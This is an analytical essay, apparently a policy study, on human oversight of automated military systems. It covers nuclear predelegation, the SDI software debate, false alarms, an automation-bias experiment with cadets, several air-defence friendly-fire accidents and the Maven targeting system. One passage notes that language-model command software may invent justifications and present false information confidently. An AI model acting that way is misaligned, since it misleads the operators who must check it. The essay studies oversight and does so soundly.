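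The Cuban missile crisis showed how earlier choices can limit a later leader. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs ordered air defences around Florida to use only conventional explosives, unless events elsewhere indicated a wider attack. The commander of NORAD replied that most batteries of Nike-Hercules, the Army's main anti-aircraft missile, had no conventional warheads. A general in the Pentagon's war room asked whether this was true across the country and learned that it mostly was, though 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The order could work in Florida because the battalion on its way there did carry conventional warheads. Elsewhere, leaders who wanted to defend the country without nuclear weapons would have had almost no conventional warheads to use.

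Eisenhower gave this authority to generals, who could notice that something looked odd and hold back. Software follows its rule in every case that fits, including cases the rule's author never imagined. However, engineers can test software on thousands of simulated attacks, and nobody could have tested a general such as Partridge that many times.

### The 1980s argument over automatic space defence

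The push for automation began before computers could do much of the work. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes 1954 to 1960 as a period when the military tried to react faster while staying reliable. It built a computerised network called SAGE to connect its warning and air defence systems. The new command systems of the period ran into high costs and delays. Then long-range missiles arrived, which would reach their targets much sooner than bombers.

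Reagan's 1983 proposal for a missile shield became the Strategic Defense Initiative. The same year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published a plan for its Strategic Computing programme. The plan predicted that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so quickly that it would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. But it acknowledged that commanders worried about what autonomous systems might do as peace turned into war, when rules of engagement can change fast.

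At a hearing in April 1984, senators asked administration officials whether a president could take part in a decision to fire at missiles during the boost phase. The officials accepted that a computer might have to make that decision. Forty years later, Lamb and colleagues assumed there would be no time to decide, which leads to the same conclusion.

Critics then turned to the software. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (Jacky, 2023) collects Jacky's articles from the period, including a 1985 piece in The Atlantic that was among the first to explain this problem to general readers. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel to the programme that year. He argued that nobody could trust such software because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack.

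That October three other computer scientists told a Senate subcommittee that critics were wrong to think software errors, such as an accidental firing, would doom a space defence or set off a nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Limits ‘Star Wars,’ Pentagon Says* (1985). A panel working for the programme suggested simplifying the software by letting groups of weapons act with little central coordination. That would reduce the chance of one error disabling everything, but would also make it harder for a president to stop the whole system at once.

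The United States never built the system, so neither side could prove its case. Software has improved a lot since then, and engineers can now simulate far more attacks. Parnas's objection is harder to answer, because a simulation includes only the situations its designers thought of.

### What minutes of doubt were worth

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected the missiles, and none had. Within minutes they concluded that the alarm was false, but by then American fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president on board. The alarm was caused by data from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system.

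On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the false alarm is sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

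In the earlier example of one attack among 10,000 harmless events, a single alarm had about a 9 per cent chance of being real. Suppose a second sensor is equally good and makes unrelated errors. Both would raise a false alarm for only one harmless event in a million, compared with one in 1,000 for a single sensor, so an alarm from both would have about a 99 per cent chance of being real. A few minutes spent checking a second sensor can therefore show that an alarm that seemed probably false is almost certainly real.

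Written rules could supply some of this doubt. In 1979 they largely did, because staff were expected to check a warning against the sensors behind it. A computer could make the same check in a second. But whoever writes the rule has to guess where errors will enter. A program that compared two displays drawing on the same contaminated data would have found no discrepancy.

Petrov's reasoning is harder to turn into a rule. A rule that ignored attacks by five missiles or fewer would have prevented a disaster in 1983, but it would invite an enemy to attack with five. Golden Dome's first stage would defend against attacks of about that size. A rule could instead give less weight to a new sensor, but officials would first have to admit that the equipment they had just bought might be faulty.

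A rule could also require ground radar to confirm the launch. That is sensible for a leader considering retaliation, because the warhead takes about half an hour to arrive. It would be too slow for boost-phase interception, because a distant radar detects the missile only after it has risen above the horizon, and its engines may have stopped by then. Boost-phase interceptors would have to be launched mainly on satellite data, which gave a false alarm in 1983.

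Modern defences have some advantages over the system Petrov used. Several satellites can observe the same place from different angles, so a reflection that triggers a false alarm on one is unlikely to do so on all of them. Satellites running the same software may still share a fault. A mistaken interceptor launch would also do much less damage than a mistaken nuclear strike.

### Who may raise the level of automation

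Guetlein plans to keep people fully in the loop in peacetime and automate more as the threat grows, so his plan depends on when peacetime ends. Gopalaswamy and Dant compare this to a slider and complain that Guetlein has described it "without deciding who moves it". They add that nuclear command has faced such questions for 70 years and has settled them through doctrine and law. The records from 1956 to 1962 show a less settled picture, with a vague order to Partridge, a draft with gaps in its definition of attack, and a Pentagon that had to ask during a crisis which warheads its batteries held.

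The Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956) is a partial precedent for declaring that the threat has risen. It allowed certain commanders to declare a "defense emergency", after which the civilian commission would hand its weapons to the military. The declaration changed who held the weapons but did not permit anyone to use them. With Golden Dome, raising the level of automation would both change who controls the weapons and permit their use, because it would remove the person who might have refused to fire.

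If the president alone could raise the level, an elected leader would be accountable for it, but an attack designed to kill the president might succeed before the level was raised. Giving the power to the head of Northern Command would solve this problem and put a general in much the same position as Partridge. Software that counted launches or measured jamming could raise the level fastest. But a sensor error could then cause the software to raise the level, removing the human check that might have caught the error.

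Lowering the level again may be harder than raising it, since whoever does so takes the blame if an attack follows. Eisenhower's instructions addressed this problem by making the commander's authority last "only until it is possible" to communicate with the president or a successor. A similar limit on automation could return the system to human approval after, say, an hour unless someone renewed the order.

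An adversary could trigger the change on purpose by launching a few cheap decoy rockets, which Lamb and colleagues list among the countermeasures to boost-phase defence. The system would then waste interceptors on the decoys and might also hit a civilian rocket launched that day. The adversary could also prepare an attack slowly enough to keep the system in its peacetime setting. Keeping the trigger secret would make both tricks harder, though an adversary could still stage launches and watch how the Americans reacted.

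Requiring a person to confirm the danger from several sources would protect against many of these tricks, but it could take minutes, and the first missiles would have finished their boost phase by then. Raising the level helps against those missiles only if someone does it before any missile is launched. At that stage there is no trajectory to calculate, so the person deciding has to guess what a foreign government intends from troop movements, intercepted messages and threats. An adversary can fake many of those signs, and Guetlein's public description leaves open who would judge whether they were real.

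## Whether people at the console check the machine

The better people are at judging a machine's advice, the more a defence loses when automation replaces their approval. Automation bias could lead a crew to follow wrong advice and shoot down an airliner. The crew could also let a warhead through by rejecting correct advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

Experiments can measure both errors because the experimenter knows the right answer. Accidents involve real weapons and people under real strain, but investigators have to work out afterwards what each person saw and believed.

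### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, describes the most relevant experiment. In May 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

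Each participant looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. A guide showed three features to compare: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They read either that this adviser had undergone extensive testing or that it was still being tested. They could then keep their first answer or change it. The researchers had decided at random whether the advice would be right.

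The error count covers only the easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was hidden and nobody could have checked the advice. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

Those percentages understate the harm of wrong advice, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test used AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds, close to the reported 516. Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on only the rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The predicted error rate was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

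Both rates are far below the 60 to 80 per cent that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite for high-stakes settings, perhaps partly because participants in this test studied the picture and committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An air-defence operator usually sees the software's label first and has no picture to study, so the test probably made independent judgement easier than it would be at a console.

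The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Cadets "rejected" correct AI advice, meaning they kept their first answer when the AI was right, in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and civilians did so in 45.1 per cent. For cadets, that was 229 of 516 rounds. Random assignment should have produced correct advice in roughly 258 of those rounds, so cadets kept their first answer almost nine times in ten when the AI was right. The most likely explanation is that most of these cadets had been right from the start, so the AI agreed with them and they had nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

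### Why the cadets did better

The cadets were better at the task itself. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, so some of the civilians' mistakes may have been sensible decisions that turned out badly. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

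The cadets also knew more about AI and were more doubtful of it. About 14 per cent of them answered both knowledge questions correctly. Civilians tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while cadets tended to disagree slightly. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be responsible but say they cannot prove it. People who choose a military academy and are accepted may also differ from other students before training begins. In Kahn and colleagues' model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would make the error.

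Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Advice from the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, and the cadets could not check the claim about testing. The researchers nevertheless treat the cadets' preference for it as a sign of good judgement, since a well-tested system normally deserves more trust. An engineer or contractor who tells a crew that a system is thoroughly tested may change how often the crew defers to it, whether or not the tests covered the situation the crew will face.

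A real fire-control system would also be right far more often than half the time. That accuracy helps the defence but can make operators less careful, because someone who has seen a thousand correct labels has little reason to examine the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

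### What the experiments leave out

The cadets risked nothing, and they earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for finishing a survey that took about 12 minutes. They were students in an introductory course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Experienced officers may be better at spotting a bad recommendation, or they may have learned to rely on their equipment. Each cadet also worked alone, whereas the members of an air-defence crew pass information to one another, and any of them can distort or correct it.

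The three-year gap between the samples may matter too, because people's trust in AI advice could well have changed between 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology, but this is fair only for the part of the task that involves recognising wings and tails.

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The test covered only the first error, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In missile defence, the second error would mean overlooking a real missile.

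The advice the cadets received was a sentence or two long and gave no reasons. Newer command software that uses language models can give reasons. CSET warns that these models may present false information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. The cadet results therefore apply more closely to a console that labels a track than to a chatbot that gives reasons for a strike.

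Horowitz and Kahn published a larger study in 2024, with a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The 702 civilians are a subset of that sample, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. In the larger study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a little familiarity with AI could make an operator worse at checking it.

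Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment studied American military officers, a population closer to the people who would be at the console. He showed them descriptions of hypothetical AI systems with different features and measured how much they would trust each one. Summarising his research, Kahn and colleagues say that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. These are opinions about hypothetical systems, and an officer who insists on strict oversight in a survey might still approve a doubtful target at two in the morning, after several real attacks.

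### USS Vincennes, 1988

In three of the best-documented air-defence accidents, official investigators compared what the equipment showed with what the crew believed.

| Accident | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Time to decide | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian transponder code | An Iranian fighter descending towards the ship | 3 minutes 40 seconds | None |
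| Patriot and a British Tornado, March 2003 | A missile homing on the battery's radar | The same | About 1 minute | None announced |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | "Unknown" aircraft | Houthi cruise missiles | Enough to prevent the accident, according to investigators | Withheld by the Navy |

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

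Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy, found more narrowly that Aegis had recorded the right data but had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and could not determine an aircraft's type by itself. The crew had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", which was standard for an aircraft taking off from an Iranian airfield that fighters also used. They then had to work out what it was from its height, speed and transponder code, and from the airline timetable.

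The crew made several mistakes. One operator reported a transponder code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the operator's equipment was probably still interrogating the area around the airfield, where it had picked up a military aircraft. Someone checked the timetable and missed the flight, which had left late. Once the crew believed they were tracking an F-14, they began to interpret other information to fit. They told the captain the aircraft was descending past about 7,800 feet, although the ship's data showed it at around 12,000 feet and climbing.

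The crew therefore trusted one machine reading too much and misread others that were right. They had no recommendation to reject, so Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense. It still supports part of Kahn and colleagues' point, because the people between the data and the captain, Will Rogers, made the information worse. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his combat system.

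Rogers could not easily check it. He was directing the gun battle at the same time, and the large screen in front of him was designed to show where the aircraft was but not its height. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, he depended on someone else to read a smaller display and tell him.

Senior commanders had set the rules Rogers was following. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark, in May 1987, commanders in the Gulf had orders not to wait for an attacker to fire first. Rogers told his superior that he intended to engage the aircraft, and the superior agreed provided that he warned it first. The crew sent several radio warnings and got no reply. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was no threat, but he did not press that view on Rogers before the missiles were launched.

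### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The first Patriot accident of the Iraq war is a much clearer case of people accepting a machine's error. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on a radar's signal. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence.

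The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board traced much of the error of mistaking the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile to the criteria Patriot used to recognise such missiles. The criteria were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat, and a friendly jet descending towards the battery could fit them. The crew also interrogated the Tornado's identification transponder but got no answer, probably because the transponder had failed.

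The crew had few other ways of finding out what the object was. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not readily consult the wider air-defence network. According to the board, the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on recognising false alarms. A crew that waits may die if the missile is real, but the board thought that in this case a delay would probably have given the software time to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed.

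These soldiers followed their rules of engagement, and the board thought those rules gave friendly aircraft too little protection. The soldiers' own bias would be an odd main explanation for the accident, since the Army had taught them to trust the label and given them little else to go on. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that if staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standing procedures, the cause is a decision higher up in the organisation.

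On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the operators mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot had fired a missile at a Patriot radar after detecting that it was locking on to his aircraft.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, or around 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. Even an error rate of one friendly aircraft shot down per 20,000 flights would be expected to bring down two aircraft over 41,000 flights, which is the number Patriot shot down.

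The panel said that Patriot's operating method was largely automatic and that this design would suit heavy missile attacks. The people who chose the method had prepared for that kind of war, but in Iraq the batteries faced a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile struck, and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Gettysburg's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis,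 an armed group in Yemen, had been firing at American ships.

The ship's Identification Friend or Foe equipment, which recognises friendly aircraft by their transponders, had been failing on and off for weeks. It sometimes showed out-of-date information or failed to display a friendly aircraft's reply, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the crew changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the fault.

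That ignorance made a missing reply look like stronger evidence of a missile than it was. In an invented example, 95 per cent of the objects approaching a ship are friendly aircraft and 5 per cent are enemy missiles, which never send a friendly reply. If the equipment misses only 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, an object with no reply has about an 84 per cent chance of being a missile. If it misses half of them, the chance is under 10 per cent. An operator who had not been told that the equipment was broken could therefore reason correctly from a missing reply and still badly overestimate the chance of a missile.

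Other sources of information that might have corrected the mistake were also impaired. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, had gone down for about three hours earlier that evening. A surveillance aircraft overhead was having problems with its radar. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before firing.

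The investigators still thought people could have prevented the accident. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, that those on watch across the strike group had enough information and time but did not challenge one another forcefully. The strike group's lawyer, one of the first on its staff to notice something wrong, saw the marking for a friendly aircraft on a track that others had called a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, which is longer than the boost phase of either North Korean missile that Lamb and colleagues studied.

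The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong on the information available to him, but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. The Gettysburg, which was in charge of the group's air defence, had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had no part in planning that day's mission. The carrier's air wing had sent out an air-defence briefing that the responsible commander had not fully approved and that did not reach every unit. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up.

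The software fault is the hardest part of the accident to trace to a person. According to TWZ, Navy officials said the identification fault existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. But the Navy's short public account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to poor joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion in the group. It omits the identification fault, so someone who read only that account would think the whole problem lay with the sailors.

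Officials said they had taken "accountability actions" but would not say against whom. The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left at the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy also uses "relieved" for a routine change of command, so his departure does not show that he lost his job over the accident. Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone responsible for the software was held accountable for the fault.

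### Friendly fire in 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed the losses and said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*. The Congressional Research Service also lists the jets as friendly-fire losses, Valduga (2026) reported in September in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

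It is less clear whether a machine's advice contributed to the shootdown. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles. Its sources said that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the American jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If the report is right, an automated missile battery did not shoot down the jets. But these accounts do not establish whether a person or software classified them as hostile.

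Another loss followed on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 went down near Iran. Investigators believe that another American fighter shot it down, according to Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*. The 2026 cases show that pilots and crews still mistake friends for enemies in a crowded war, but they are not yet useful evidence about whether people check machines.

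### When approval works as a check

The crews in these accidents all had the power to hold fire. Wood and Rebera point out that putting a person in or on the loop does not ensure that the person can intervene. The person may misunderstand the system, fail to follow every step, react too slowly or defer to the machine. The Vincennes case shows that a person may also intervene and be wrong.

An approval step can therefore do harm as well as good. Suppose a reviewer stops half the mistaken engagements but refuses one correct engagement in ten. In the earlier example of one attack among 10,000 harmless events, about 91 of every 100 alarms were false. For every 100 alarms, the reviewer would prevent about 45 mistaken shots and let through about one missile. With 100 attacks among the same number of harmless events, about nine of every 100 alarms were false. The same reviewer would then prevent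 four or five mistaken shots per 100 alarms and let through about nine missiles. If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a false engagement, the review is worth having in the first case but harmful in the second.

The arithmetic again supports Guetlein's sliding scale, but only where war makes attacks a much larger share of what the sensors detect, which does not always happen. The Patriot crews in 2003 and the Gettysburg's crew in 2024 were at war, with friendly aircraft all around them. A rule that raised automation whenever fighting began would have given the operators less say when human doubt was most useful.

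To catch half the mistakes, the reviewer in the example also needs some way to recognise them. The participants in the aircraft experiment had a picture, and Petrov knew that the ground radars had detected nothing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a label, no transponder signal and a minute to decide. A reviewer who sees only the software's conclusion will stop hardly any of its mistakes and may still refuse some correct engagements out of nervousness, so requiring human approval adds delay and almost no protection.

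Much of what went wrong began before anyone sat down at a console. Designers left the airliner's height off the main screen on the Vincennes. Engineers wrote the overly broad criteria that the Tornado matched, and the Army taught its crews to trust the result. Someone wrote or approved the faulty identification software on the Gettysburg. This evidence supports a milder form of the concern about technical advisers, since none of these people was trying to take decisions away from a commander, and most probably never imagined the situation in which their choice would matter.

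But how well the operators perform clearly makes some difference too, even when the design is poor. More than 30 American warships took part in the same long campaign, and although the identification fault was widespread, many of them never shot down a friendly jet. The cadets also made only about half as many automation-bias errors as the civilians, who had the same pictures and the same advice.

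The difference human checks make is hard to measure from accidents, because shooting down the wrong aircraft leads to an inquiry, while correctly refusing a bad recommendation may leave only a line in a log. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire. An operator may have doubted the label, which would mean the human check worked, or the jet may simply have landed first by luck.

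## Whether fewer people now shape the decision

Many people contributed to those air-defence accidents, from the engineers who wrote the software to the admirals who planned the missions. Critics of military AI expect fewer people to shape military decisions. Whether the number has fallen depends on how many people shaped them before, and Ronald Reagan's decision to pursue a missile shield in space suggests that there were sometimes very few.

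### How Reagan came to back a shield in space

In 1981 Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the industrialist Karl Bendetsen founded High Frontier, a group that promoted missile defence from orbit. Their plan called for 432 satellites, each carrying 50 small homing weapons. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, joined them, although he favoured an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion in space. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012) reports that Pentagon analysts dismissed the technology as "one view graph deep", a view graph being a slide for an overhead projector.

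High Frontier didn't have to persuade those analysts, because some of its members had political connections to the White House. Edwin Meese, the President's counsellor, and George Keyworth, his science adviser and a protégé of Teller's, invited the group to present its ideas, and it briefed Reagan twice. The Department of Defense had little part in developing the proposal.

Reagan announced the new goal on 23 March 1983, in a short passage at the end of a routine televised speech on defence. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, drafted the passage as Keyworth looked on, and Reagan rewrote it by hand. Few senior officials knew about it until just before the broadcast. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, was one of a handful who managed to tone it down slightly.

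Reagan's science adviser, Keyworth, had been involved in missile defence long before the speech, although critics often say that Reagan consulted him too late, and that may be true of the speech itself. Keyworth had helped High Frontier to reach the President and had set up a panel of the White House Science Council to study the possibilities. The panel's recommendations were lukewarm. Reagan had heard some expert doubt, but it did not persuade him and he went ahead.

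Reagan had also held the idea for years. As governor of California in the 1960s, he accepted Teller's invitation to a briefing on missile defence at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. During his 1976 presidential campaign, before High Frontier existed, he attacked the policy of deterring war by threatening mutual destruction. Before the 1983 speech, he discussed the general idea with his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

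So it is at least as plausible that Reagan chose advisers who agreed with him as that they steered his decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader loses little by relying on advisers who share her aims. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Reagan did not understand the science, so he could choose the goal without being able to judge whether it was achievable. Teller, an enthusiast, had also briefed him in the 1960s, and that advice may have shaped the belief Reagan later brought to office.

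### What the critics could do

In April 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter judged the prospect of a successful defence using lasers and particle beams "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". On 4 June the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked the office to withdraw the paper, which the Pentagon said contained many errors.

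The office's director, John Gibbons, asked three outsiders to review the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms. They were the physicist Charles Townes, the former Pentagon under secretary William Perry, and a retired Air Force general. All three advised him not to withdraw the paper, and he did not.

Much of this comes from Warner's (1984) attack on the office, *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*. Warner argues that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to strategic defence and that Carter's paper had revealed secrets. He also points out that the paper cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the office's congressional board. The Heritage Foundation published both Warner's report and High Frontier's plan, so he was hardly neutral. Still, his objection to the reviewers is reasonable, since sceptics were less likely to find weaknesses in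 a sceptical paper.

The dispute also shows how much access Congress had. Carter and his supervisor held higher security clearances than any member's personal staff, and Carter spent three days at Livermore, where scientists briefed him on the X-ray laser. He could therefore examine the secret work and tell the public whether he found it convincing.

David Parnas, the computer scientist who thought that nobody could properly test the software for a space defence, resigned from the programme's advisory panel on computing in June 1985. He publicly explained why in a set of short essays. He had worked on military software for years, so supporters of the programme could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of weapons in general. He lost his influence over the panel's advice, and the panel carried on without him, but outside scientists could now read his argument and test it against their own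 experience.

Congress had more direct power because it controlled the money. The table combines the budgets of the Defense and Energy Departments, using figures from AIP's *SDI*, an article in the January 1987 issue of Physics Today.

| Fiscal year | Planned before the speech | Requested | Appropriated | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.74 billion | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 81% |
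| 1986 | $2.10 billion | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 78% |
| 1987 | $2.55 billion | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 65% |

Over the three years, the administration wanted to spend about $5 billion more than the Pentagon had planned before the speech. Congress allowed about $1.9 billion of that increase. High Frontier and Teller had helped to start the programme, but hundreds of legislators decided how large it would become. The United States spent about $30 billion on it before the Clinton administration downgraded and renamed it in 1993.

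These checks worked because the programme was slow. Nobody had built the shield yet, so critics had years to argue and Congress could reconsider the budget every autumn. Once a system is in service, changing a firing threshold in its software may need no new money or vote, and outsiders may never learn about it.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

People who say that AI concentrates military decisions in fewer hands may mean that fewer staff do the work, that fewer people set the rules, or that leaders decide less. Each of these could happen without the others. For example, a headquarters might replace a thousand clerks with software while the same general still approves every strike. One contractor might choose the software's settings at a ministry that has kept all its staff.

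The best-known evidence concerns staff numbers. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) writes that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people in its own targeting cell. The 2003 cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history, had more than 2,000 staff.

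The corps achieved this in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units that could fire. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She studied how the Army built the system, and she does not define "performance" or give data for the comparison. The figure probably comes from people who built or used Maven.

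Even if the comparison is right, the two numbers may count different things. The 20 are the people in the cell, while the 2,000 include staff who supported one. A similar count for Maven would have to add the satellite operators and the software suppliers' engineers, some of whom sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Practice targets also don't move into crowded streets or turn out to have been misidentified.

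Later writers have sometimes overstated the claim. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites Probasco's study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to find targets accurately, but the hundredfold difference she reports is in the number of people.

A large cut in staff is believable because much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software took over all the collecting, 60 people could do the analysis that 2,000 did before. Cukor has an interest in praising his own project, and his percentages are surely rough, but by his figures a staff could shrink enormously without losing much of its judgement.

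Army leaders hope Maven will go further and let a unit make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, with 72 seconds for each one. At that pace, they would have to skip some of the judgement or leave it to the software.

The evidence therefore moderately supports the claim that fewer staff can do this work. However, it comes from targeting on land. Missile-defence crews were already small, and a crew of five soldiers could not be cut a hundredfold.

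### Who shaped Maven

A small group of officers strongly influenced what Maven became. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely to operations and found an ally in Joe O'Callaghan, an Army artillery officer who led the work at the 18th Airborne Corps. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged their progress by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets. That was a reasonable measure for a commander, but developers tend to build what their customer measures. If Kurilla had counted how many wrongly chosen targets the soldiers caught, the developers might have built something different.

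Ordinary soldiers also influenced their software, far more than the Patriot crews of 2003 had influenced theirs. The developers released changes every 90 days and tested them in exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched an algorithm off because they no longer trusted it.

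At least 21 companies took part, and some people Probasco interviewed put the number as high as 70, but their influence was unequal. A contractor called ECS Federal brought companies in and removed them. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main supplier of the screens and the software that moved a target from one person to the next, so it largely designed what a soldier saw.

### Maven in the war with Iran

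*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before.

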